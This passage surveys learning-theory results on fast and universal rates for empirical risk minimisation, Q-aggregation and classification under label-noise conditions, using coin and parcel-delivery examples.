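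More tied members make the problem harder. Lecué and Mendelson (2010), in *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm*, replace Mendelson's unspecified constant with one proportional to $H$, the expected maximum of Gaussian variables with the same covariances as the tied members' loss differences. If one of the best members is isolated from the others, the lower bound is of order $H/\sqrt n$ for large enough $n$. The expected maximum of $M$ independent standard Gaussians grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, from 3.2 for a thousand to 4.9 for a million, so $H$ grows at this rate when $M$ unrelated members tie. The theorem thus recovers the classical $\sqrt{\log(M)/n}$, but $M$ counts only the tied members, however many worse ones the class contains.

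### Stochastic mixability

Mehta and Williamson (2014), in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*, use a different condition to separate fast problems from slow ones. A problem is *stochastically mixable* if some $\eta > 0$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\eta g_f} \le 1 \quad\text{for every } f \in F,$$

where $g_f$ is the loss difference between $f$ and $f^*$. The condition limits how often, and by how much, a member can beat $f^*$ on single records. If losses lie between 0 and $V$, a class of $M$ members satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $n$,

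$$P\ell_{\hat f}-P\ell_{f^*} \le \frac{6\max(V,1/\eta^*)\,\big(\log M+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{n},$$

where $\eta^*$ is the largest $\eta$ that works. The proof bounds the probability that a member with excess risk $\Delta$ does at least as well as $f^*$ on the sample. For $V = 1$ this is at most $e^{-0.18\min(\eta^*,1)\,n\Delta}$, with $\Delta$ in the exponent where Hoeffding's inequality has $\Delta^2$.

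For the coin, solving the condition gives $\eta^* = \log\frac{1/2+\varepsilon}{1/2-\varepsilon}$, which is about $4\varepsilon$, or twice the gap, so the exponent is of order $n\Delta^2$. With 10,000 tosses and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.011 at $\varepsilon=0.05$. This is below the gap of 0.1, so ERM must have chosen correctly. At $\varepsilon=0.005$ the bound is 0.11, more than ten times the gap of 0.01, so it doesn't rule out the wrong choice.

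Mehta and Williamson also prove a partial converse. If the problem is still not stochastically mixable after every member close to $f^*$, except $f^*$ itself, is removed from the class, then the class has at least two best members with different losses. They describe stochastic mixability as a kind of effective convexity, meaning that a non-convex class that satisfies it behaves like a convex one for risk minimisation.

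Their extension to infinite classes of VC type has a $\log n$ factor and a constant of 1,080 in the proof. Even for a class of dimension 1, the bound at 95% confidence exceeds 1 for samples of fewer than about 25,000 records.

### Averaging instead of selecting

The lower bounds apply to learners that select one member. Squared error rewards averaging. For weights $\rho_k$ that add up to 1, the average predictor $f_\rho = \sum_k\rho_kf_k$ satisfies

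$$P\ell_{f_\rho} = \sum_k \rho_k\,P\ell_{f_k} - P\Big[\sum_k\rho_k(f_k-f_\rho)^2\Big].$$

The last term is the variance of the members' predictions under the weights, averaged over inputs. For the coin with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the constants 0 and 1 both have risk near $1/2$, while the constant $1/2$ has risk $1/4$, so its excess risk relative to the class is $-0.245$. When two members have nearly equal risk but very different predictions, their average has lower risk than either.

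Averaging gains little when the members nearly agree. Suppose the class contains two constants a distance $h$ apart, and the mean of the target lies a distance $t$ from their midpoint. Choosing the wrong constant gives excess risk $2ht$, and a sample cannot reliably identify the right one if $t$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The midpoint has positive excess risk only if $h < 4t$, and that excess is then below $ht$, which is at most of order $1/n$. For a general class of $M$ members, the smallest achievable worst-case excess risk is of order $\log(M)/n$, compared with $\sqrt{\log(M)/n}$ for learners that select a single member.

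The gain from combining predictors depends on the curvature of the loss. Lecué and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation*, recall that with a linear loss even combined predictors cannot achieve a worst-case excess risk below order $\sqrt{\log(M)/n}$.

One way to average is to run ERM over the convex hull of the class, the set of all weighted averages of its members. Lee and colleagues recommended this in the conference version of their paper, since the best risk over the hull is never higher than over the class. But the hull of many predictors can be much richer than the original class, and Lecué and Rigollet point out that ERM over it also does not achieve the $\log(M)/n$ rate.

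### The star estimator and offset complexity

Jean-Yves Audibert's *star estimator* searches only a small part of the hull. It first finds the ERM choice $\hat g$, then minimises the empirical risk again over the line segments that join $\hat g$ to each other member. If another member has the same empirical risk as $\hat g$ and lies at distance $d$ from it on the sample, their midpoint has an empirical risk lower by $d^2/4$. The second step therefore lowers the empirical risk exactly when another member nearly ties with $\hat g$ but makes different predictions.

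Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, turn this into an inequality that holds on every sample. For the star estimator $\hat f$ and any member $h$ of the class,

$$P_n\ell_h - P_n\ell_{\hat f} \ge \tfrac1{18}\,P_n(\hat f-h)^2.$$

For ERM, the left side is only guaranteed to be nonnegative. The extra term replaces the variance condition without restricting the class or the distribution. On a convex class, the star estimator is ERM, and the constant improves from $1/18$ to 1.

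For bounded data the inequality leads to a bound on the expected excess risk in terms of the *offset Rademacher complexity*,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_h\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma_ih(X_i)-C\,h(X_i)^2\big),$$

where $h$ ranges over a set built from differences between members. A function far from zero can correlate strongly with the random signs, but the negative square outweighs the gain. Localisation thus happens inside the definition, and nobody has to solve for a fixed point. For all linear functions of $d$ features, the quantity is exactly $d/(4Cn)$ whenever the sample determines the weights.

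For a single function with values $v_i$, the expected value of $\exp\big(2C\sum_i(\sigma_iv_i-Cv_i^2)\big)$ is at most 1, because $\mathbb{E}\,e^{s\sigma_i}\le e^{s^2/2}$. The expected maximum of this exponential over $N$ fixed functions is then at most $N$, so the offset complexity is at most $\log(N)/(2Cn)$. This bound has no square root and needs no condition on gaps. However, with predictions and targets between 0 and 1, the constants of Liang and colleagues multiply $\log(N)/n$ by about 900, before allowing for the segments.

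Their high-probability version also requires that sample averages of squares not fall far below their means. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2024), in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, remove that requirement for bounded data. They assume that the estimator satisfies an inequality like the one above, and their results cover infinite and non-convex classes. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) extends the inequality to other curved losses.

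High-probability bounds need separate proofs here because the excess risk of an average can be negative, so large gains on most samples can offset large losses on others in the expected excess risk. Audibert showed that the progressive mixture rule, an older averaging method, attains an excess risk of $\log(M)/n$ on average over samples but not with high probability.

### Q-aggregation

Dai, Rigollet and Zhang (2012), in *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation*, introduced another method for Gaussian regression with fixed inputs. Lecué and Rigollet extended it to random inputs and to all Lipschitz, strongly convex losses. *Q-aggregation* chooses the weights that minimise

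$$\tfrac12\,P_n\ell_{f_\rho} + \tfrac12\sum_k\rho_k\,P_n\ell_{f_k}.$$

For squared error, Q-aggregation minimises the weighted average of the members' empirical risks minus half the variance of their predictions. Subtracting the full variance would give ERM over the convex hull, and subtracting none would give plain ERM.

With probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, its excess risk is at most $\beta(\log M+2x)/n$, where $\beta$ depends on the loss. For squared error with predictions and targets between 0 and 1, their conditions allow $\beta$ to be about 80. With a thousand members and 95% confidence, this bound becomes smaller than the classical ERM bound once there are about 50,000 records.

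In the coin example, Q-aggregation gives the prediction 1 a weight of $2m-\frac12$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $m$ is the fraction of heads in the sample. For a coin with heads probability 0.55, the weight is near 0.6, and the resulting prediction has a much lower risk than either constant. For a coin with heads probability 0.9, $m$ is almost certainly above $3/4$, so the weight is exactly 1. If heads is the likelier side, the excess risk is positive only when $m$ falls more than $1/4$ below the true probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most $e^{-n/8}$, which is less than four in a million for 100 tosses. The bound holds for any bias, even when the two constants have nearly equal risk.

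### Fast on every problem and in the worst case

Høgsgaard and colleagues asked in 2026 whether one method can attain both kinds of guarantee under squared error. By the gap bound, ERM returns a best member on each fixed finite problem except with exponentially small probability, but its worst-case excess risk is no better than order $\sqrt{\log(M)/n}$. Methods that average have to attain $\log(M)/n$ in the worst case while keeping the exponential decay on each fixed problem.

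The worst-case guarantee can hold on average over samples, at one confidence level given to the method in advance, or at all confidence levels at once, which is the strongest of the three versions.

| Method | Worst case of order $\log(M)/n$ | Exponentially fast on each fixed problem |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | yes |
| Exponential weights | on average only | yes, but never exactly zero excess risk in some problems |
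| Discarding poor members, then combining the rest | at a preset confidence level | yes |
| Progressive mixture | on average only | no |
| Bernstein online aggregation | at all levels | no |
| Star estimator | at all levels | no |
| Q-aggregation | at all levels | yes |

Exponential weights gives each member a weight that falls exponentially with its empirical risk, so the weights of bad members become tiny but never reach zero. Other methods first discard every member whose empirical risk exceeds the lowest by more than a threshold. The threshold shrinks as the sample grows, so eventually only best members remain. However, each threshold suits one confidence level, and Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that the excess risk is too large at another.

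Progressive mixture and Bernstein online aggregation average the successive predictors they form as records arrive. The first predictor has seen no data, yet its weight in the average is about $1/n$. Whatever it predicts, there is a problem with a two-member class on which the expected excess risk is at least $1/(8(n+1)^2)$. Starting the average at a fixed later record does not restore exponential rates. Starting it at record $n/2$ does so for progressive mixture, but whether progressive mixture then keeps its worst-case guarantee is an open question.

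The star estimator can do worse than Q-aggregation because it mixes in a worse predictor on weak evidence. Let $X$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability and let $Y$ be an independent fair coin. The class contains the constant $1/2$, which is best, and the function that predicts $Y = X$, whose excess risk is $1/4$. Among $n$ records, let $s$ be the fraction with $Y = X$ minus the fraction with $Y \ne X$. Whenever $s$ is positive, the star estimator moves a fraction $s$ of the way towards the worse predictor, and its expected excess risk is exactly $1/(8n)$. Minimising the Q-aggregation objective shows that it moves only if $s > 1/4$, which has probability at most $e^{-n/32}$. At 1,000 records the star estimator's expected excess risk is 0.000125, and Q-aggregation returns the constant $1/2$ except with probability below $10^{-13}$.

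Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that on every fixed finite problem, the probability that Q-aggregation has positive excess risk is at most $Ce^{-cn}$, where $C$ and $c$ depend on the problem. The proof minimises the Q-aggregation objective with true risks in place of empirical ones, and splits into two cases. If some mixture brings the objective below the lowest risk in the class, as for the coin with heads probability 0.55, then that mixture beats $f^*$ by a fixed margin, which also holds on the sample with high probability. Otherwise, moving weight from $f^*$ to another member either raises the objective at a fixed rate or does no harm. This also carries over to the sample with high probability, and the weights of harmful members are then exactly zero. This version of Q-aggregation has no prior over the members. Adding the Kullback–Leibler penalty common in Bayesian versions keeps every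 weight positive, and the excess risk then shrinks exponentially but doesn't always reach zero.

### Infinitely many members

For countably infinite classes, guarantees for each fixed problem can conflict with worst-case guarantees. Some of these classes admit only arbitrarily slow rates. If a best member always exists, Høgsgaard and colleagues construct a learner whose probability of positive excess risk on each fixed problem falls like $e^{-c\varphi(n)}$, for any $\varphi$ that tends to infinity more slowly than $n$. Yet for some classes that meet this condition, every deterministic learner has a worst-case expected excess risk of at least $1/4$ at every sample size, and always predicting $1/2$ achieves this bound.

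They therefore consider only problems where one learner has a vanishing worst-case error and another has an error that falls exponentially fast on each distribution. Even then, a single learner may not be able to do both. In their example, the inputs are whole numbers. The class contains the constant $1/2$ and, for each $i$, a function that equals 1 at $i$ and $1/2$ elsewhere.

Suppose every label is a fair coin toss and larger inputs are exponentially rarer. The constant $1/2$ is then the best predictor. An input with probability $1/\varphi(n)$ appears about $n/\varphi(n)$ times, and its labels are all 1 with probability about $2^{-n/\varphi(n)}$. A learner that is exponentially fast on this distribution must still return the constant $1/2$ on nearly all samples where this happens. But such samples are common under another distribution, where that input is the largest and its label is always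 1. Returning $1/2$ there gives an excess risk of about $1/(4\varphi(n))$.

The theorem makes this precise for every learner and every function $\varphi(n) \ge 4$. For infinitely many $n$, either the probability of positive excess risk on one fixed distribution is at least of order $e^{-cn/\varphi(n)}$, or the excess risk on some distribution is at least of order $1/\varphi(n)$ with probability at least $9/20$. If $\varphi(n) = \sqrt n$ and a learner's excess risk is well below $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability on every distribution, then on some fixed distribution its probability of positive excess risk is at least of order $e^{-c\sqrt n}$ for infinitely many $n$.

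Q-aggregation reaches this limit. It trains both learners on one half of the data and uses the other half to choose the weights between their predictors. A prior and a penalty strength set the balance between the guarantees. The method cannot escape the trade-off because both predictors depend on the sample. The difference between their risks may shrink as $n$ grows, so the method again has to separate two nearly equal members using the second half of the data.

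## Classification with noisy labels

In regression with squared error, the average of two different predictors has a lower risk than the average of their risks, so a convex class satisfies the variance condition. A class with more than one yes-or-no classifier is never convex, because the average of two different classifiers equals one half wherever they disagree. In classification, the variance condition therefore has to come from the labels.

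### From label noise to the variance condition

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a parcel travelling $x$ km arrives late. No predictor has lower risk than the *Bayes classifier*, which answers "late" when $\eta(x)$ exceeds one half. Suppose that the class contains it, so that it is the best member $f^*$. Where another member $f$ gives the opposite answer, $f$ is wrong more often than $f^*$ by $|2\eta(x)-1|$. The excess risk of $f$ is therefore

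$$P(\ell_f-\ell_{f^*}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2\eta(X)-1|\;\mathbf 1\{f(X)\ne f^*(X)\}\big].$$

*Massart's noise condition* requires $|2\eta(x)-1| \ge h$ for every $x$, where the constant $h$ is the noise margin. With $h = 0.2$, the likelier answer is right at least 60% of the time for every parcel, and with $h = 1$ the labels have no noise. Let $\rho$ be the probability that $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The formula then gives an excess risk of at least $h\rho$. The loss difference is $\pm1$ where the two disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its variance is at most $\rho$, and the variance condition holds with $B = 1/h$. In the earlier example, parcels were late 57.5% of the time just beyond 400 km and 42.5% of the time just short of it, so $h = 0.15$ and $B$ is about 6.7, as before.

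A sudden jump of this kind is rare in practice. If the probability of lateness rises smoothly with distance, it passes through one half somewhere, and no positive $h$ works. The condition of Mammen and Tsybakov allows very noisy inputs as long as they are uncommon. In the version of Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, there is an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $t > 0$,

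$$\Pr\big(|\eta(X)-\tfrac12| \le t\big) \le C\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

To turn this into a variance condition, ignore the inputs with $|\eta-\frac12| \le t$. On the remaining disagreements $f$ loses at least $2t$ each time, so its excess risk is at least $2t\,(\rho - Ct^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)})$. Choose $t$ so that the subtracted term equals $\rho/2$. The excess risk is then at least $t\rho$, which is a constant times $\rho^{1/\alpha}$. Equivalently, for some constant $a$,

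$$\rho \le a\,(\text{excess risk})^\alpha.$$

Suppose that distances are spread evenly up to 1,000 km and that $\eta(x) = \frac12 + (x-400)/1250$. A threshold 10 km from the best one disagrees with it on 1% of parcels and has an excess risk of 0.00008. At 1 km, the disagreement is ten times smaller and the excess risk is a hundred times smaller. In general, a threshold that disagrees with the best one on a fraction $\rho$ of parcels has an excess risk of $0.8\rho^2$, so $\alpha = 1/2$. Logistic regression models behave similarly whenever some inputs have scores near zero.

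Bartlett and colleagues note that conditions of this type play the same role in classification as convexity does for squared error. But the classification results also require the Bayes classifier to belong to the class. Suppose that parcels are late exactly when they travel between 500 and 750 km, because longer journeys go by air. The labels have no noise, yet the threshold at 500 km and the rule "never late" each misjudge 25% of parcels. If the 750 km boundary moves slightly, the two rules are almost tied for best in the class, and ERM then has the slow rate in the worst case.

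### The fast rate for a VC class

The localisation argument now needs only the complexity of the members near $f^*$. If a member disagrees with $f^*$ with probability $\rho$, its loss difference is nonzero on about $n\rho$ of the $n$ records. A class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(en/d)^d$ patterns on the sample, so Massart's lemma bounds the local complexity by about $\sqrt{2\rho d\log(en/d)/n}$. Leave out the logarithm and the constant for a moment. An excess risk of $\varepsilon$ implies $\rho \le \varepsilon/h$, and the loop from the localisation argument gives

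$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{\rho d}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon d}{nh}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{d}{nh}.$$

Under the condition of Mammen and Tsybakov, $\rho \le a\varepsilon^\alpha$, and the same argument gives $\varepsilon \le (ad/n)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$. For the smoothly varying parcels, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$.

The logarithm can shrink but not always disappear. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, bound the expected excess risk of ERM by a constant times

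$$\frac{d}{nh}\Big(1+\log\frac{nh^2}{d}\Big)\quad\text{if } h > \sqrt{d/n},$$

and by a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ otherwise. The quantity inside the logarithm is $1/\rho$ at the fixed point, where $\rho = d/(nh^2)$. For $d = 10$ and $h = 0.2$, and with constants left out, the bounds are:

| Records | $d/(nh)$ | With the logarithm | Slow rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
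| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | 0.01 |

The fast and slow rates are equal at $n = d/h^2 = 250$. Below that, the noise margin is too small to affect the bound. At 10,000 records the fast rate is 0.005 and the slow rate is 0.032, but the logarithm removes most of this advantage. With the logarithm included, the fast bound beats the slow one only from about 3,100 records, which makes the burn-in twelve times as long.

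No method can do better than the smaller of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $d/(nh)$, up to a constant. To see why, suppose that the firm has ten rare routes, each carrying 1/400 of its parcels, and that all other parcels arrive on time. The class contains every way of labelling the ten routes, so its VC dimension is 10. On each route, parcels are late with probability either 0.4 or 0.6. In 10,000 records each route appears about 25 times, and the majority among 25 parcels is wrong about 15% of the time. Each wrong route adds $0.2/400 = 0.0005$ to the excess risk, so the expected excess risk is about 0.0008. In general, each route needs about $1/h^2$ records before the majority becomes reliable. A worst-case distribution therefore gives each of $d$ routes a probability of about $1/(nh^2)$, and the excess risk is of order $d/(nh)$. These probabilities can sum to at most 1, which requires $n \ge d/h^2$, the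 same burn-in as in the upper bound.

The fast rate is possible even when the risk $L^*$ of the Bayes classifier is not small. Earlier bounds, which Massart and Nédélec take from the work of Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi, are of order $\sqrt{L^*d/n}$ up to logarithms. If the more likely label of every parcel is correct exactly 75% of the time, then $L^* = 1/4$ and these bounds give the slow rate, $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithms. But the margin is $h = 1/2$, so the margin bound is of order $d/n$ up to logarithms.

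Classes too rich to have a finite VC dimension can also benefit from a margin. Massart and Nédélec measure richness by the exponent $r$, between 0 and 1, for which the logarithm of the number of pairs of functions needed to bracket every member to within $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-r}$. For a fixed margin and a fixed distribution of inputs, ERM's excess risk is of order $n^{-1/(1+r)}$. Koltchinskii's fixed point gives the same exponent for rich classes.

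### When the logarithm is real

Localisation improves the bound in two separate ways. The noise margin changes the rate from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$. The complexity term can also shrink if the class has a simple structure near $f^*$, and this determines whether the logarithmic factor remains. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, point out that many localised bounds keep only the gain from the margin and still measure the complexity of the whole class.

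Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang introduced the *star number*, a measure of local structure. It is the largest number $s$ of inputs for which the class contains some $f_0$ and, for each input, another member that differs from $f_0$ on that input and agrees with it on the others. For thresholds $s = 2$, because moving a threshold can change the label of the nearest input on either side alone, but cannot change a third input's label without also changing one of those two. Intervals on the line have a VC dimension of only 2 but an infinite star number, because a short interval can pick out any single point. Half-planes also have an infinite star number, because a straight line can separate any one of finitely many points on a circle from the rest.

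The star number controls how much of the input space is in dispute near $f^*$. Thresholds that disagree with $f^*$ on at most 1% of parcels all make their different predictions within the same 2% of parcels. Half-planes that each disagree with $f^*$ on 1% of cases can together put every case in dispute. The pattern count in Massart's lemma only has to cover the disputed records, so a small star number makes the logarithm small. As Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke recall, a result of Evarist Giné and Vladimir Koltchinskii implies a bound on ERM's excess risk of order

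$$\frac{d}{nh}\log\Big(\min\Big\{\frac{nh^2}{d},\,s\Big\}\Big) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{nh}.$$

The logarithm is necessary for half-planes in the worst case. Massart and Nédélec prove that, for linear classifiers on two or more features, no method has a worst-case excess risk below a constant times $(1-h)\frac{d}{nh}\big(1+\log\frac{nh^2}{d}\big)$. Linear classifiers on nine features have VC dimension 10, so the third column of the table describes their worst case better than the second, at least up to constants. However, the worst case depends on an unfavourable distribution of inputs. Balcan and Long showed that ERM over linear classifiers through the origin learns faster under some well-behaved input distributions.

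The VC dimension and the star number together do not determine how well ERM does. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke compare two classes on a set of $s$ inputs, both with VC dimension $d$ and star number $s$. One contains every predictor that answers "yes" on at most $d$ inputs. The other allows any answers on $d-1$ particular inputs and at most one "yes" among the rest. Without noise, ERM's worst-case error is of order $d\log(\min\{s,n\}/d)/n$ for the first class and $(d+\log\min\{s,n\})/n$ for the second. Ignoring constants, these are 0.0069 and 0.0019 when $d = 10$ and $s = n = 10{,}000$.

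Their replacement is a *local entropy*. For $n$ inputs and a member $f$ of the class, consider the members that differ from $f$ on at most $\gamma/h$ of the inputs, and the largest collection of these in which any two differ on more than $\gamma/2$ inputs. The local entropy at $\gamma$ is the logarithm of the largest size this collection can have over all choices of the inputs, of $f$, and of a radius at least $\gamma$ used in place of $\gamma$. Its fixed point $\gamma^*$ is the largest whole number $\gamma$ for which $h\gamma$ is at most the local entropy. When $h > \sqrt{d/n}$, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times $\gamma^*/n$.

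For thresholds, about $2\gamma/h$ patterns lie within $\gamma/h$ of $f$. They form a row, and taking one in every $\gamma/2$ leaves about $4/h$. This number does not depend on $\gamma$ or $n$, so $\gamma^*$ is about $\log(4/h)/h$, or 15 for $h = 0.2$, and the bound falls like $1/n$ with no logarithm of $n$. For linear classifiers, $\gamma^*$ lies between constant multiples of $\frac dh\log\frac{nh^2}{d}$ and $\frac dh\log\frac{nh}{d}$, so the bound keeps a logarithm of $n$.

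Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke also prove a lower bound for every learner in terms of a similar fixed point. For classes that satisfy a regularity condition on the radius, the two bounds match up to constants as long as $h$ stays away from 0 and 1. When $h$ is near 0, an extra $\log(1/h)$ makes their upper bound too large. When $h$ is near 1, ERM is no longer optimal for every class, because other learners can reach $d/n$ on noiseless data.

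Under the weaker condition of Mammen and Tsybakov, a logarithm separated the best upper and lower bounds for twenty years. ERM has an excess risk of at most order $\big(\frac dn\log\frac nd\big)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$, while the lower bound for all learners has no logarithm. In 2026 Hanneke and colleagues closed the gap with an algorithm that attains

$$\Big(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$$

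for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, once the sample is large enough. The algorithm splits the inputs into regions with different noise levels and returns a member of the class whose error satisfies a separate limit in each region. With $d = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, and constants left out, removing the logarithm lowers the bound from 0.036 to 0.010. This does not contradict the result for half-planes, because for $\alpha < 1$ even the improved rate is slower than $(\log n)/n$.

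### When the distribution stays fixed

All these bounds are uniform over the distributions that satisfy a noise condition. A firm that cannot vouch for any noise condition can use the universal rates that Hanneke and Xu proved in 2025, which describe how fast ERM's excess risk falls on the firm's own distribution as records accumulate. The rate is exponential for finite classes, $o(n^{-1/2})$ for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow for classes of infinite VC dimension.

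The $o(n^{-1/2})$ bound comes from localisation without any variance condition. A class of finite VC dimension is totally bounded, so for any tolerance, finitely many members approximate all the others to within it. As $\delta$ shrinks, members with an excess risk of at most $\delta$ therefore get closer to some predictor with the lowest risk. Let $\rho(\delta)$ be the largest probability with which such a member disagrees with the nearest of these best predictors. ERM's excess risk is then at most of order $\sqrt{\rho(\delta)\,d\log(1/\rho(\delta))/n}$ at the fixed point, which is $o(n^{-1/2})$ because $\rho(\delta)$ tends to zero. Hanneke and Xu take the smaller of this bound and the classical one of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. How soon the localised bound becomes the smaller depends on how quickly $\rho(\delta)$ shrinks under the unknown distribution.

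Exact ties for best predictor keep Koltchinskii's near-best sets from shrinking, but they don't cause a problem here. The argument uses the distance to the *nearest* best predictor, so ERM can end up close to any of them.

### Why an infinite class loses the exponential rate

Suppose the courier allows a threshold at any whole number of kilometres, with no upper limit. At every distance, parcels are on time more often than late, so the best rule is never to predict "late". No threshold equals this rule, but high thresholds come arbitrarily close to it. A parcel has distance $k$ with probability $p_k$, and parcels at that distance are late with probability $\frac12-\varepsilon_k$. Both $p_k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ shrink towards zero as $k$ grows.

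When the sample size is $n = 1/(8\varepsilon_k^2)$ for some $k$, late parcels at distance $k$ outnumber punctual ones with probability at least about one tenth. If longer distances have a total probability of at most $1/n$, the sample contains none of them with probability at least about 0.37. When both events happen, the threshold at $k$ fits the sample better than "never late" does. ERM then predicts "late" at $k$ or at some shorter distance, so its excess risk is at least $2p_k\varepsilon_k = p_k/\sqrt{2n}$. Its expected excess risk is therefore at least about $0.026\,p_k/\sqrt n$.

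The distribution can repeat this at infinitely many sample sizes, with distances chosen so that $p_k$ shrinks as slowly as we like compared with $n$. So for any rate that is $o(n^{-1/2})$, there is a distribution for which the excess risk of ERM exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. This distribution violates Massart's condition, because $\varepsilon_k$ tends to zero. If the margin stayed above a fixed $h$, the excess risk of ERM on the same class would shrink at a rate of about $1/n$.

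The same construction works on every infinite class because every such class has an *eluder sequence*, an infinite sequence of labelled inputs such that, for each $k$, some member labels the first $k-1$ inputs correctly and the $k$-th incorrectly. We can build one by repeatedly choosing an input on which the remaining members disagree, giving it a label that infinitely many of them assign, and keeping only those members. Such a label always exists because there are only two labels and infinitely many members remain. A finite class eventually runs out of members, so it keeps its gap and its exponential rate.

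### Two conditions on the target

Some targets are easy to learn even in an infinite class. Hanneke and Xu call $h^*$ a *target* of a distribution if it has the lowest risk that members of the class can attain or approach, and members come arbitrarily close to it. They state two conditions, each of which must hold for every distribution with target $h^*$:

1. There is a positive gap between the risk of $h^*$ and that of any member with higher risk.
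2. For some $\varepsilon_0 > 0$, the members with excess risk between 0 and $\varepsilon_0$ form a set of finite VC dimension.

For classes whose empirical risks converge uniformly to the true risks under every fixed distribution, these two conditions determine ERM's rate. If there is a positive gap, the excess risk falls exponentially. If there is no gap but the near-best members have finite VC dimension, the rate is $o(n^{-1/2})$. If neither condition holds, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Neither condition involves the VC dimension of the whole class.

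One of their examples shows the difference. It divides the inputs into groups of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The class contains every predictor that answers "yes" only within a single group, and also the predictor that always answers "yes". Its VC dimension is infinite because each group can carry any pattern of labels. If "always yes" is the target and has a lower risk than "always no", predictors that answer "yes" only in a rare group are clearly worse than the target, because they behave almost like "always no". Only finitely many members remain near the target, so there is a gap and ERM converges exponentially fast. If "always no" is the target instead, the predictors from all the large, rare groups are close to it, and ERM can be arbitrarily slow on the same class.

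The conditions cover every distribution with the given target because a distribution can have two tied targets, one isolated within the class and the other with infinitely many members near it. ERM may then choose a member near the second, even though the first is isolated. Hanneke and Xu construct a distribution of this kind for which ERM does not achieve an exponential rate. They instead classify distributions by the Bayes classifier, whether or not it belongs to the class. ERM then achieves an exponential rate exactly when the class has no infinite eluder sequence labelled by the Bayes classifier, which is a property of the class alone.

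### Labels without noise

Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out the noiseless case first. In that case ERM returns some hypothesis in the class that makes no mistakes on the sample, and the theorem gives the rate for the worst such choice. Four rates are possible instead of three: $e^{-n}$, $1/n$, $(\log n)/n$ and arbitrarily slow.

Thresholds on the whole numbers have the rate $1/n$. Suppose that the true label is always "no". A threshold fits the sample if it lies above the largest number in the sample, so the worst such threshold misclassifies every larger number. Under a suitable distribution, these larger numbers have total probability of order $1/n$ for infinitely many $n$.

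The class of *singletons*, each of which equals "yes" on exactly one whole number, has the rate $(\log n)/n$. If the true answer is again always "no", ERM may return the singleton at any number missing from the sample. Suppose 1,400 numbers are equally likely. After 10,000 draws, about one of them is still missing on average, and its singleton has an error of 1/1,400, or about 0.0007, compared with $1/n = 0.0001$. The logarithm comes from the number of draws needed to see every number at least once.

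Singletons have an infinite star number and thresholds have a star number of 2, but Hanneke and Xu found that the star number does not determine which of the two rates holds. The rate is $(\log n)/n$ when the class has an infinite sequence of ever larger star-shaped sets, each still available after the learner has seen all the inputs in the earlier sets. The star number does matter for the uniform rates of ERM on noiseless data, which are $1/n$ when it is finite.

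Much of this slowness arises because ERM can choose badly among members that fit the data equally well. For singletons, a learner can answer "no" until it sees a "yes" and then return the singleton at that number. This learner learns exponentially fast on noiseless data.

### The best rates of any learner

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) determines the best possible rates when the learner need not be ERM or return a member of the class. With noisy labels, the best rate is $e^{-n}$ for a finite class, and $e^{-o(n)}$, $o(n^{-1/2})$ or arbitrarily slow for an infinite class. The rate $e^{-o(n)}$ means that, for any chosen $\psi$ that grows more slowly than $n$, a learner can achieve $e^{-\psi(n)}$, but no learner achieves an exponential rate on every distribution.

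The best rate for an infinite class depends on whether it has either of two kinds of infinite tree. A *Littlestone tree* is a branching sequence of inputs in which each answer, "yes" or "no", leads to a new input, and every finite path of answers agrees with some member of the class. If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the best rate is $e^{-o(n)}$. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree, because the remaining interval can always be halved. Thresholds on the whole numbers do not, because once an input $k$ is labelled as past the threshold, only finitely many thresholds remain. A *VCL tree* has one input at the first step, two at the second, three at the third and so on, and allows every combination of answers at each step. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have the rate $o(n^{-1/2})$. Classes with an infinite VCL tree can only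 have arbitrarily slow rates.

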